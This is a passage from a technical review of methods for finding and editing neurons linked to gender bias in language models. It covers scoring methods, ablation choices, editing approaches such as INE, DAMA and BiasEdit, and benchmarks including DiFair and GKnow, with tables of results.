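The type of score may explain some of the differences in where these neurons are found, but it doesn't explain two of the studies above. Activation scores could favor neurons that detect gendered words in the input, which tend to be early, while output-based scores could favor neurons close to the prediction. Tang and colleagues found something similar for languages, with neurons clustered in the bottom layers, which process the text, and the top layers, which produce the output words. However, BiasScore is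 an activation score and picks out neurons in the last layer, while Vig and colleagues measured effects on the output and found the strongest ones in the embedding and first layer.

The position in the sentence explains much more. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2023) applied one output-based method to LLaMA-7B at several positions. It added noise to the profession word, then restored the original output of one feed-forward layer at a time and measured how the gap between "he" and "she" recovered. Layers 0 to 5 mattered most at the profession word, and layers 18 to 25 at the last word. *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found a related split in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, where early feed-forward layers were important at the occupation and late attention layers at the last word. Its layer boundaries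 are imprecise because it restored ten layers at a time and GPT-J has only 28.

A transformer's design makes some of this split inevitable. Whatever a layer adds at "nurse" can reach the end of the sentence only through attention in a later layer. No layer follows the last one, so nothing it adds at "nurse" can change the next word after "The nurse said that". Any measured effect at the profession word must therefore fall to zero at the top of the model. At the last word, the effect instead starts at zero at the bottom, because attention must first bring in gender information from earlier words. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) concentrates on attention heads for this reason.

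You and Martra average the same kind of activation over all the words, so position can't explain why they disagree. The main difference is that You and colleagues divide by the spread of a neuron's activations, while Martra and colleagues use raw differences. *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs* (2024) reports unusually large activations at this point in the early and late layers of gated models, so a raw difference could be large in the last layer just because the activations there are large. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has checked it on Martra's scores. An easy test would be to divide each difference by the neuron's usual spread.

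Averaging over all the words also distorts BiasScore. At every word before the end of the prompt, the last layer only helps predict the next word of the prompt, which is already fixed. Differences in that layer at those words count towards the score but cannot affect the continuation.

Even output-based scores measured at one position can favour different layers. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) found that scoring neurons by how much they raise a probability favours the deepest layers, while using the log-probability brings in more neurons from somewhat earlier ones. Effects can also remain large far from the layers where they peak. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), which compared prompts written in gender-associated styles, layers 0 to 7 of 28 had the largest effects, but layer 22 still had more than four-fifths of the maximum.

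The original explanation may still be partly right for You's neurons, many of which probably detect gendered words. A proper test would require computing both an activation score and an output-based score for the same model and sentences, separately at the job word and the last word. A late peak at the last word may be more useful for ablation. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose the later layers partly because these seemed to carry less factual gender information, so changing them should do less harm to how the model handles words like "mother".

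### Cost, data and typical failures

| Method | Computing needed | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying values one neuron at a time | One run per neuron per sentence pair, about 458,000 for Llama-3.1-8B | Matched sentence pairs | Finds neurons for factual gender if one sentence says "man" |
| Attribution patching | Two runs and one backward pass per pair | Matched sentence pairs | Misses neurons where the output has levelled off |
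| Integrated gap gradients | About 20 backward passes per layer, if scaled together | Sentences with two competing words | Can pick a neuron that was cancelling out the bias |
| LAPE | One run over the text | Large labelled texts; 100 million tokens per language in the original | Rejects neurons that fire on only a few words |
| sNeuron-TST | One run over the text | Labelled text in each category | Picks generally busy neurons and harms fluency |
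| Exclusivity scores | One run over the text | 6,880 sentences per gender for InclusiveGender | Finds detectors of gendered words that may not affect stereotypes |
| BiasScore | Two runs per pair | A few dozen pairs with equal numbers of tokens | Mixes neurons that increase bias with neurons that reduce it |

Researchers who already have activations for matched pairs can also estimate the direction of a neuron's effect with almost no extra computation. They can take the difference in the neuron's activation at the last word of the two prompts and multiply it by $(u_{\text{she}} - u_{\text{he}}) \cdot v$, where $v$ is the neuron's output vector. The result estimates how much, and in which direction, the neuron shifts the log-odds of "she" between the prompts. The estimate works best in late layers because it leaves out what later layers do with the neuron's output. For early layers, attribution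 patching is the better choice.

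## Switching neurons off or editing them

A high score only makes a neuron a candidate. To test whether it contributes to a stereotype, and to weaken the stereotype if it does, a researcher has to change what the neuron adds to the residual stream. If neuron $k$ normally has activation $m_k$ and the researcher replaces this with $\tilde m_k$, the layer's output changes by

$$\Delta F = (\tilde m_k - m_k)\, v_k$$

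Every later layer then takes the changed residual stream as input. The size of the disturbance depends on how far the neuron's new value is from its usual one, which for some neurons is very far from zero.

### What to put in place of an activation

| Method | New activation | What the neuron still conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean-ablation | Its average over a set of reference sentences | Whatever those sentences have in common |
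| Resample-ablation | Its value in another sentence, drawn at random | A normal signal, but from the wrong sentence |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that changes the model's predictions least | The least disruptive constant |
| Scaling | Its usual value times a factor such as 0.5 | A weaker version of the same signal |

Zero-ablation is the simplest method, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model. Suppose a neuron's activation was between 4 and 6 on every text in training. Later layers have adapted to a stream that always contains about five times the neuron's output vector. Setting the activation to zero gives those layers an input unlike any they had in training, which can disrupt their own activations even if the neuron carried no information about the sentence. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits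 from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this explanation for why zeroing is harsher than averaging. In its experiments, more of the model had to be kept to maintain performance when the unneeded parts were zeroed than when they were averaged.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage caused by ablation. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. They ablated attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as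 replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its mean. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero-ablation therefore came from the choice of zero.

Setting a single neuron to zero is usually less of a problem than zeroing a head or block, because ReLU neurons are exactly zero on much of their input and many gated neurons are close to zero most of the time. Zeroing is risky for the minority of neurons with large, steady activations, and replacing their activations with an average is safer.

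The average has to come from suitable reference sentences, though. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean-ablation deletes information that varies across these sentences and keeps what is constant. If they are all about nurses, the average still contains the push towards "she". A balanced set needs equal numbers of stereotypically male and female jobs, and each position in the sentence should have its own average.

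Ablation can also make a neuron look less important than it is, because later layers can partly compensate for an ablated component, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes. The same paper describes resample-ablation as probably the most principled option, because every replacement is a value the model actually produces. However, resample-ablation needs many random draws per sentence, and a model that receives a random gender signal each time is not suitable for use.

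Multiplying a neuron's activation by a factor between 0 and 1 weakens the neuron without switching it off. Suppose that after "nurse" one neuron adds 1.0 to the log-odds of "she" and the rest of the model subtracts 0.3. Zeroing the neuron makes the model favour "he" by 0.3, whereas multiplying its activation by 0.3 makes the two pronouns equally likely. The right factor differs between sentences, so any single factor is a compromise. Liu and colleagues set activations to zero in their Bias Neuron Suppression method, but suggest that a more refined method might do better. In *Attention Speaks Volumes*, Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2024) scale attention instead of neurons, in the layers where they find the most bias. Their bias score improved by 0.28 points on average, while perplexity rose by 0.82%. Factors above 1 are also possible. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) strengthens neurons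 that it associates with knowledge about bias.

### Temporary and permanent changes

A researcher can switch off a neuron by setting its activation to zero while the model runs, or by setting its weights to zero and saving the model. Both methods give identical predictions if the activation is set to zero at every position. In a gated neuron, zeroing any one of the three vectors ($g_k$, $a_k$ or $v_k$) is enough, because that makes $m_k v_k$ zero.

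The temporary version is better for experiments because it is easy to undo and can apply to a single position, such as the last word. The permanent version needs no extra code when the model runs. However, further training can restore the neuron if only its output vector is set to zero, because the neuron still has an activation and the vector still receives a gradient. Setting all three vectors to zero keeps the neuron off, since every gradient is then zero too. Permanent mean-ablation takes slightly more work because the layer needs a constant term $\bar m_k v_k$, which most Llama-type models have no parameter for.

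### How many neurons to cut, and the random control

The rankings have no natural cutoff. Liu and colleagues selected every neuron that scored above a threshold, Gamboa and colleagues cut 500, and Martra and colleagues tried 1 to 40 and found that bias sometimes fell and then rose again. Researchers should therefore test several cutoffs, such as the top 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 neurons. For each one, they record the signed gap between "she" and "he" for every job, using sentences set aside for this purpose, and the model's error on ordinary text. A sensible choice is the smallest number after which the gap stops shrinking, provided the error has barely changed. The final test then needs sentences that weren't used to choose the number.

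Martra and colleagues offer a way to keep important neurons off the list from the start. They combine their BiasScore with an estimate of how much the model depends on the neuron, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{FairnessPruningScore} = \alpha \cdot \text{BiasScore} + (1-\alpha)(1 - \text{Importance})$$

A lower $\alpha$ protects important neurons more strongly. The importance estimate comes from the range of a neuron's weights, so it takes little compute, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing the neuron.

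Changing random neurons is a necessary control because almost any damage can change a bias score. Lin and colleagues found that random changes alone reduced one model's WinoBias gap by roughly 40%. The control should switch off the same number of neurons in the same layers, with similar average activations, because an unmatched random set is too easy to beat. It should also be repeated with many random sets. With 19 sets, a chosen set that is no different from the random ones has a 1 in 20 chance of coming out best.

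### CommonWords and the log-probability score

Yu and Ananiadou give the most detailed account of gender neurons in a large model. They began with a new test, CommonWords, because models may have seen older benchmarks in training. It has 100 words in each of five categories (traits, actions, professions, hobbies and colours), with four templates per category. "The nurse is a man" and "The nurse is a woman" form one pair. Other templates reverse the order ("The man is a nurse") or ask a question.

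The paper compares how surprising the two sentences in each pair are to the model, a measure it calls entropy. In Llama-7B, the male sentence was less surprising for 80.3% of professions and 93.8% of traits. Across five models and all categories, the figure ranged from 51.5% to 97.5%. This is good evidence that the models favour men by default, but it is little evidence about stereotypes. A model that strongly linked 50 jobs to women and 50 to men would get the ideal score of 50%, while one that preferred "man" by the same small amount for every job would get 100%.

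To rank neurons, they use a score from their earlier *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. It measures how much a neuron's contribution raises the log-probability of a word $w$ when the researcher applies the final word matrix directly to the residual stream:

$$\text{Imp} = \log p(w \mid h^{l-1} + A^l + m_k v_k) - \log p(w \mid h^{l-1} + A^l)$$

This finds neurons that promote the word directly, mostly in late layers. Yu and Ananiadou call them value neurons. To find earlier neurons, which they call query neurons, they add up the dot products of each feed-forward neuron's output vector with the input vectors of the most important attention neurons. A high total means that the attention neurons respond to the early neuron's output.

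The first score, like ordinary integrated gradients, uses one word instead of the difference between two words, so it can also pick out neurons that promote "woman" and "man" equally.

### Four neurons and two sentences

Yu and Ananiadou traced "The guard is a" and "The nurse is a" through Llama-7B and found four neurons whose activations had opposite signs in the two sentences:

| Neuron | Words at the top of its list | Activation for "guard" | Activation for "nurse" |
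|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, feed-forward 17 | herself, woman, actress | −0.04 | 0.15 |
| Layer 14, feed-forward 6938 | himself, male | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| Layer 18, head 7, attention 56 | himself, gentleman | 0.38 | −0.41 |
| Layer 20, feed-forward 3114 | herself, mother, woman | −0.03 | 1.09 |

The first two respond at the job word. The attention neuron carries the gender information to the last word, where neuron 3114 uses it to make particular words more likely. In a separate test that supports the middle step, Yu and Ananiadou switched off whole attention heads one at a time and found that head 7 in layer 18 had the largest effect on the gap.

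All four neurons push towards "man" after "guard" and towards "woman" after "nurse", because a negative activation reverses a neuron's list. Setting them to zero removes both pushes, but the two can differ in size. Suppose one unit of activation in either of the last two neurons shifts the log-odds between "woman" and "man" by 1. After "guard", these two neurons contribute 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.41 towards "man", so zeroing them multiplies the odds of "woman" by about 1.5. After "nurse", they contribute 0.41 + 1.09 = 1.50 towards "woman", so zeroing them divides the odds of "woman" by about 4.5. Zeroing would therefore weaken the female stereotype much more than the male one. If the model already favours "man" for most jobs, that could leave more male predictions overall.

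Mean-ablation over the two sentences would set neuron 3114 to 0.53 and the attention neuron to −0.015 in both. Their combined contribution would be 0.545 towards "woman" in each sentence, and the odds would change by a factor of 2.6, in opposite directions for the two sentences. Either method makes these two neurons contribute equally for nurses and guards, but the methods leave different overall gender leans, so the signed gap for each job is worth recording.

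Zeroing the first two neurons works indirectly. It leaves less gender information at the job word, so the attention neuron passes less on to neuron 3114. The four effects therefore overlap, and adding up the effects of switching off each neuron doesn't give the effect of switching off all four together.

Other sentences share some of the same neurons. The ten neurons with the highest average scores were among the top 300 in more than 60% of 1,000 CommonWords cases. For longer lists, the figure dropped to about 30%. A short list therefore covers part of the bias in many sentences, but the rest depends more on the specific word.

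### Two neurons that the whole model depends on

The same search found neurons in the first layers that respond to the marker at the start of the text. Their activations are very large and their word lists are meaningless. Yu and Ananiadou call them general neurons and suggest that they make common words more likely. Setting the weights of two of them (neurons 7003 and 4090 in layer 2) to zero cut reading comprehension scores from 63.5% to 31.5% and arithmetic scores from 51.9% to 7.5%.

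For example, the damage changed the model's answer to "3+5=" from 8 to 1. Activation fell from 3.79 to 0.48 in a layer 19 neuron with "eight", "VIII" and "8" near the top of its list, and from 8.43 to 3.97 in a layer 25 neuron that promotes "six" and "eight". Two weaker number neurons in layers 11 and 12 changed sign, so they suppressed the words they had promoted. By comparison, cutting an ordinary neuron from the nurse sentence changed those two by only 0.8% on average, and the answer stayed 8.

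This is probably an extreme case of the problem with setting activations to zero. Nothing comes before the start marker, and a model of this type cannot look ahead, so a neuron's activation there is the same for every text and holds no information about what the text says. Replacing it with its average at that position would change nothing, whereas the trained model never produces zero there. The two neurons also act at other positions, but much of the harm probably comes from later layers losing a large constant that they rely on.

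Using more sentences doesn't solve the problem. Both neurons stayed in the top ten when Yu and Ananiadou averaged the scores over 1,000 cases.

### Interpretable neuron editing

Their selection rule, interpretable neuron editing (INE), has three steps:

1. Take the top 50 feed-forward value neurons, the top 50 attention value neurons and the top 50 feed-forward query neurons on CommonWords.
2. Find the position where each neuron matters most, and discard those that matter most at the start marker.
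3. Switch off the remaining candidates one at a time, measure the change on CommonWords and on arithmetic, and keep 50 that reduce the gap without harming the sums.

The third step would be far too slow for all 483,328 neurons but is quick for 150 or fewer. The researchers then set the weights of the 50 chosen neurons to zero.

They compared the result with fine-tuning on 1,000 CommonWords sentences with the stereotypes reversed, such as "The nurse is a man". The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In the table below, ICAT is the combined StereoSet score (higher is better), and WinoGender is the average difference in entropy between paired sentences (lower is better). The other columns are percentages of correct answers on everyday physics (PIQA), school science (ARC Easy), reading comprehension (RACE) and arithmetic.

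| Model | Version | ICAT | WinoGender | PIQA | ARC Easy | RACE | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | original | 58.5 | 0.95 | 78.8 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 51.9 |
| | INE | 61.6 | 0.81 | 78.8 | 70.5 | 63.5 | 52.0 |
| | fine-tuned | 65.3 | 0.63 | 76.6 | 62.6 | 55.5 | 54.2 |
| Llama2-7B | original | 58.9 | 1.02 | 77.8 | 70.2 | 63.5 | 55.0 |
| | INE | 58.9 | 0.84 | 77.3 | 69.6 | 63.0 | 55.1 |
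| | fine-tuned | 59.8 | 0.81 | 76.1 | 66.1 | 62.0 | 59.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | original | 60.1 | 1.16 | 77.8 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 2.4 |
| | INE | 61.0 | 1.05 | 77.5 | 72.6 | 66.5 | 2.8 |
| | fine-tuned | 65.3 | 0.88 | 76.2 | 67.7 | 64.5 | 2.3 |
| Llava-7B | original | 60.0 | 1.17 | 77.3 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 26.4 |
| | INE | 60.3 | 1.10 | 77.4 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 27.0 |
| | fine-tuned | 61.8 | 1.06 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 67.0 | 46.1 |
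| Llama3-8B | original | 59.9 | 0.98 | 80.3 | 76.5 | 65.5 | 84.3 |
| | INE | 61.4 | 0.79 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 65.5 | 83.4 |
| | fine-tuned | 70.5 | 0.66 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 65.5 | 79.7 |

INE did little harm, but it didn't remove much bias. The WinoGender difference fell by 6% to 19%, and ICAT rose by between 0 and 3.1 points. The 3.1-point rise was in Llama-7B, and it amounts to about 17 of StereoSet's 1,026 items if the model's language modelling score stayed near 95. Fine-tuning reduced bias more on both measures in all five models. It lowered ARC Easy scores by an average of 5.2 points, compared with 0.9 for INE, though it improved arithmetic in three models. Yu and Ananiadou conclude that INE strikes the best balance, which is fair if keeping the model's abilities matters most. The arithmetic results aren't an independent check on INE, because the neurons were chosen partly by using arithmetic.

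The other comparisons show why steps 2 and 3 are needed. Cutting the 50 top-scoring neurons without those steps gave Llama-7B an ICAT of 70.4, the best of any method for that model, but it also reduced the ARC Easy score to 25.4%, about chance for four-option questions, and the arithmetic score to 2.0%. Cutting the 50 neurons with the largest activations reduced Llama2-7B's WinoGender difference from 1.02 to 0.08, which is almost perfect, but also reduced its arithmetic score to zero. Cutting the 50 neurons that the logit lens ranked highest barely changed anything. None of the comparisons used random neurons, so part of INE's small gain could come from cutting any 50 neurons that can be removed without harming the model.

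*Mitigating Biases for Instruction-following Language Models via Bias Neurons Elimination* also removes neurons outright, but selects them using a model's biased answers to instructions instead of a fixed word pair. It scores neurons by their contribution to those answers and eliminates the highest-scoring ones. The paper reports less bias with no loss of task performance. Using answers to instructions better reflects how people use such models, but the selection then depends on which answers count as biased.

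### Rewriting the output weights

Editing can also change what neurons write without switching any of them off. Limisiewicz and colleagues call their version DAMA (Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation). It multiplies a layer's matrix of output vectors, $W$, by a projection:

$$W' = (I - P_c)\,W$$

$P_c$ picks out the part of a vector that lies in a chosen set of directions, and the edit subtracts that part from every output vector. In Llama-7B, the edit removed 256 of 4,096 dimensions in each of layers 21 to 29. All 99,072 feed-forward neurons in those layers keep their activations but no longer contribute to the output in the removed directions.

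The directions come from prompts about professions. For each prompt, the researchers record the layer's output at the last word, then use gradient descent to find outputs that would make the model predict "he", "she" or "they". A statistical method called partial least squares finds the directions in which the recorded outputs correlate best with the ones found by gradient descent.

They tested the edited model on professions they hadn't used for the edit. They modelled the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she" as a weighted sum of two human ratings of each word, one for stereotype and one for factual gender. A stereotype weight of 0.235 means that this difference is 23.5 percentage points higher for a job with the strongest possible male stereotype than for a job with no stereotype. They also tried LoRA and the fact-editing method MEMIT.

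| Llama-7B version | Stereotype weight | WinoBias gap (points) | StereoSet stereotype score | Perplexity | ARC Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.235 | 40.3 | 71.9 | 26.1 | 69.1% |
| DAMA | −0.005 | 31.5 | 69.3 | 28.9 | 68.3% |
| MEMIT | 0.209 | 40.5 | 72.0 | 26.1 | 68.9% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.144 | 34.4 | 62.9 | 51.1 | 66.5% |

DAMA almost eliminated the stereotype on prompts like those used to make the edit, but removed only about a fifth of the WinoBias gap. It also removed most of the weight of factual gender, a serious side effect. LoRA did better on StereoSet but nearly doubled perplexity. DAMA was less effective in the largest model, Llama-65B, where the stereotype weight fell by only a quarter and the ARC Easy score dropped by 6.2 points.

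*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) presents a successor designed to preserve directions linked to factual gender. In Llama 3 8B, the method cut the WinoBias gap from 36.8 to 18.7 points.

Unedited Llama-7B has an ICAT score of 53.7 in the DAMA paper and 58.5 in Yu and Ananiadou's. The two teams used different numbers of StereoSet items, and Yu and Ananiadou also adjusted the scores for sentence length in characters, so gains can be compared only within a paper.

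### Training a network to make the edit

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, train small editor networks to work out the weight changes. For a pair of StereoSet sentences, an editor receives the gradient of a loss and returns a change to the output matrix of a late feed-forward layer. The loss has two parts:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{stereo}} \| p_{\text{anti}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{anti}} \| p_{\text{stereo}}) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{before}}_{\text{nonsense}} \| p^{\text{after}}_{\text{nonsense}})$$

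The first two terms make the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences equally probable. The last keeps the probability of the nonsense sentence where it was, which stops the editor from reaching balance by ruining the model. Training the gender editors for Mistral-7B took about five hours. These are the gender results:

| Model | Edited layers | Stereotype score before | Stereotype score after | Change in language modelling score |
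|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | last three | 65.58 | 49.42 | −8.82 |
| Gemma-2B | second to last | 69.25 | 48.59 | −4.78 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | last three | 70.19 | 46.24 | −8.81 |
| Llama3-8B | last two | 72.25 | 49.18 | −13.42 |

These stereotype scores are much closer to 50 than those of INE or DAMA, but the comparison is misleading. Xu and colleagues also have the editors produce edits for each batch of test sentences, then average the scores over the edited models. The scores therefore seem to measure how well an editor can balance pairs it has just received, rather than how a single edited model handles new sentences.

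The check with synonyms is inconclusive. With synonyms in place of the test's key words, the unedited models already scored between 45 and 53 for gender, so there was little bias to remove. After editing, Mistral's score moved further from balance, from 48.20 to 58.17.

Llama3-8B lost 13.42 points on language modelling, which means it chose nonsense far more often, though Xu and colleagues describe the harm as slight. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%. The harm would have been much worse without the last term of the loss function. GPT2-medium, for example, would have lost 52.36 points instead of 8.82. Editing the first layers did more damage than editing the last ones, especially in Mistral and Llama3, which fits the warning about general neurons.

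### Removing a gender direction

A different approach edits the residual stream instead of individual neurons. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied it to hiring. They asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signals of race or gender, such as the name. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple prompts, but when the researchers added a real company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The models favoured women over men and, generally by a larger margin, Black candidates over White ones. A search for neurons that link nurses to women might easily have missed the gender bias, because it favoured women throughout rather than following occupational stereotypes.

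To find the gender direction in a layer, they average the residual stream over texts about men and over texts about women, then subtract one average from the other. They divide each entry by its standard deviation, so that a few entries with huge values don't dominate, and rescale the result to a vector $u$ of length 1. At every layer and every position, they then replace the stream $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u$$

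where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average readings along $u$. If texts about women average 6 on this scale and texts about men average 4, every vector moves to 5. Setting the reading to zero would move it far outside the range that the model normally produces. In early trials, this simpler method worked for two models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, which Karvonen and Marks tentatively link to their unusually large activations.

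They took the directions from a synthetic dataset of short decision scenarios and tested them on real résumés. Differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every setting and were usually below 1. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.10 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 in Gemma-3 12B. The method may not work on new kinds of text, since earlier work they cite removed only about half of the racial bias in two smaller models and generalised poorly to other prompts.

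The edit's main advantage over cutting neurons is that it resets the reading at every layer, whichever of several hundred thousand neurons wrote the gender signal and even if a later layer would restore it. It also needs no ranking of neurons and no choice of how many to cut. But it covers only one direction, and a model may also represent gender in others. It also treats "nurse" and "sister" alike, because the direction comes from texts in which the person's gender is explicit or clear from a name.

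Cutting neurons gives researchers a better chance of being selective. The edit is small, vocabulary projection gives some idea of what each neuron does, and a test like the third step of INE can rule out neurons that the model needs for something else. In the evidence so far, careful selection preserves the model's abilities but leaves most of the bias in place.

The better choice depends on how the model is used. Removing the whole gender direction is reasonable for screening job applications, because the model has no need to use a candidate's gender. A narrower edit is more suitable for translation or story writing, even if it removes less of the stereotype, because the model has to keep track of who is a sister and who is a brother.

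## Checking what the model loses

A narrow edit that weakens the link between "nurse" and "she" is suitable for translation and story writing only if the model still links "sister" to "she". Most bias tests don't measure this, but the benchmarks DiFair and GKnow test both stereotyped gender, as in "nurse", and gender that is part of a word's meaning, as in "sister".

### DiFair's combined score

For *DiFair*, Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023) collected 2,506 sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit and hid one gendered word in each. Nothing else reveals the gender in 1,522 of them, while the other 984 contain a clue, such as the word "waitress". The researchers replaced dates and most names with random ones so that a model could not rely on memorized text.

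For each sentence they take the probabilities of the likeliest masculine word and the likeliest feminine word, $p_m$ and $p_f$, and average the gap between them:

$$\text{GSS} = \overline{|p_m - p_f|}_{\text{specific}}, \qquad \text{GNS} = 1 - \overline{|p_m - p_f|}_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad \text{GIS} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{GSS} \cdot \text{GNS}}{\text{GSS} + \text{GNS}}$$

A model that always gives both words the same probability gets a perfect neutral score (GNS) but a gender-specific score (GSS) of zero, so its combined score (GIS) is also zero. A human annotator scored 93.85 out of 100, and the best model tested, XLNet-large, scored 70.01. The weakness of the gender-specific score is that it uses an absolute value, so it measures how strongly a model prefers one word over the other, not whether it prefers the correct one. A model that confidently predicts "he" for somebody's sister gets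 the same credit as one that predicts "she".

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, raised the neutral scores of BERT and RoBERTa by 20 to 30 points but lowered their gender-specific scores by more than 25. DistilBERT's first choice for the blank was a gendered word in only 58.3% of the gender-specific sentences, compared with 80.0% for BERT-base. When a model gives both the male and the female word a low probability, the gap between them is also small, so the higher neutral scores don't show that distillation made the models fairer. Zakizadeh and colleagues found that debiasing methods usually lowered gender-specific scores too.

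### The GKnow grid

Veloso and Schütze built *GKnow* for models that write from left to right. Each prompt contains one clue to gender and calls for one gendered continuation, shown here in italics:

| Clue | Pronoun | Gender | First name | Factually gendered noun | Stereotyped word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | – | She identifies as *female* | Her name is *Mary* | She is a *mother* | She is a *nurse* |
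| Gender | The woman is nice, isn't *she* | – | The woman is called *Mary* | The woman is the *sister* | The woman is a *nurse* |
| First name | Mary is nice, isn't *she* | Mary identifies as *female* | – | Mary is a *mother* | Mary is a *nurse* |
| Factually gendered noun | The sister is nice, isn't *she* | The sister identifies as *female* | The sister's name is *Mary* | – | The sister is a *nurse* |
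| Stereotyped word | The nurse is nice, isn't *she* | The nurse identifies as *female* | The nurse's name is *Mary* | The nurse is a *mother* | – |

The last row and the last column hold the eight stereotypical combinations, and the other twelve are factual. The experiments use 6,992 of the full dataset's 91,490 prompts. The main results cover only the pronoun and gender columns, because the models gave very low probabilities to the expected words in the other columns.

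The stereotyped words are 40 occupations and about 60 traits. Some are doubtful choices, such as the traits "feminine" and "masculine", which come close to stating the person's gender.

### Circuits that can do each other's task

Before turning to neurons, Veloso and Schütze looked for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to reproduce most of its behaviour on one task. They ran each prompt alongside a version with the gender switched and scored the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

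$$(z'_u - z_u)\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{5}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

The first factor is the difference between what $u$ sends in the two versions of the prompt. The second is the average sensitivity of the output to what $v$ receives, measured at five blends of the two prompts. They then added the highest-scoring connections to the circuit, 10,000 at a time, until its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour it reproduces, was at least 80%. In these models, 10,000 connections are less than 1% of the total.

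Next they ran each circuit on the other tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness was as follows:

| Task | Circuit found with nouns like "sister" | Circuit found with words like "nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun after "sister" | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Pronoun after "nurse" | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Gender after "sister" | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Gender after "nurse" | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The circuits found with stereotypes handled factual gender as well as the factual circuits did. The factual circuits did less well on stereotypes, which suggests that processing stereotypes requires the factual circuits and additional components. Olmo-7B showed a similar pattern. The type of prediction mattered more than whether the clue was a fact or a stereotype. Averaged over the published results for Llama, the pronoun circuits reached 0.85 on pronoun tasks but only 0.46 on gender tasks.

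The method exaggerates the overlap. To switch the gender of a prompt about a nurse, the researchers replaced "nurse" with a word such as "man". As in Vig and colleagues' study, this can put components that carry factual gender into the supposedly stereotypical circuit.

Circuit size also matters, because a big enough circuit can do many tasks. Llama's circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes reproduced all of the model's behaviour on prompts like "She identifies as", although it and the circuit for those prompts shared only 8% of the connections found in either. This is probably because the stereotype circuit is much larger and contains most of the other one. If it contained all of the other circuit, it would be about 12 times as large. A fair comparison would therefore include an equally large circuit for something unrelated, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

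The neuron rankings, which don't depend on a switched prompt, also overlap. Of the 100 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender after stereotyped words in Llama, 57 were also in the top 100 for factual nouns and 70 were in the top 100 for pronouns. In Olmo, the overlaps were 76 and 84. Two random lists of 100 from Llama's 458,000 neurons would almost never share a neuron.

### Switching off 10 and 50 neurons

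Veloso and Schütze ablated the top neurons for predicting gender after stereotyped words, the ones someone trying to remove the bias would choose, by setting their activations to zero. For each prompt they compared the expected answer, the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person"). The three average percentages add up to 100, so they seem to be shares of those three answers' combined probability. The last column below was calculated for this report from the published averages, not from individual answers, and leaves out the neutral word.

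| Model | Prompts | Neurons off | Expected | Opposite | Neutral | Expected, as a share of the two gendered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | stereotypical | 0 | 67.66 | 28.90 | 3.43 | 70.1% |
| | | 10 | 63.59 | 26.38 | 10.03 | 70.7% |
| | | 50 | 47.03 | 23.81 | 29.16 | 66.4% |
| | factual | 0 | 91.49 | 7.17 | 1.33 | 92.7% |
| | | 10 | 90.12 | 7.92 | 1.96 | 91.9% |
| | | 50 | 79.86 | 12.38 | 7.77 | 86.6% |
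| Olmo-7B | stereotypical | 0 | 63.66 | 26.62 | 9.72 | 70.5% |
| | | 10 | 56.29 | 29.15 | 14.55 | 65.9% |
| | | 50 | 56.26 | 31.11 | 12.63 | 64.4% |
| | factual | 0 | 90.07 | 7.95 | 1.98 | 91.9% |
| | | 10 | 85.52 | 11.37 | 3.12 | 88.3% |
| | | 50 | 82.80 | 13.49 | 3.71 | 86.0% |

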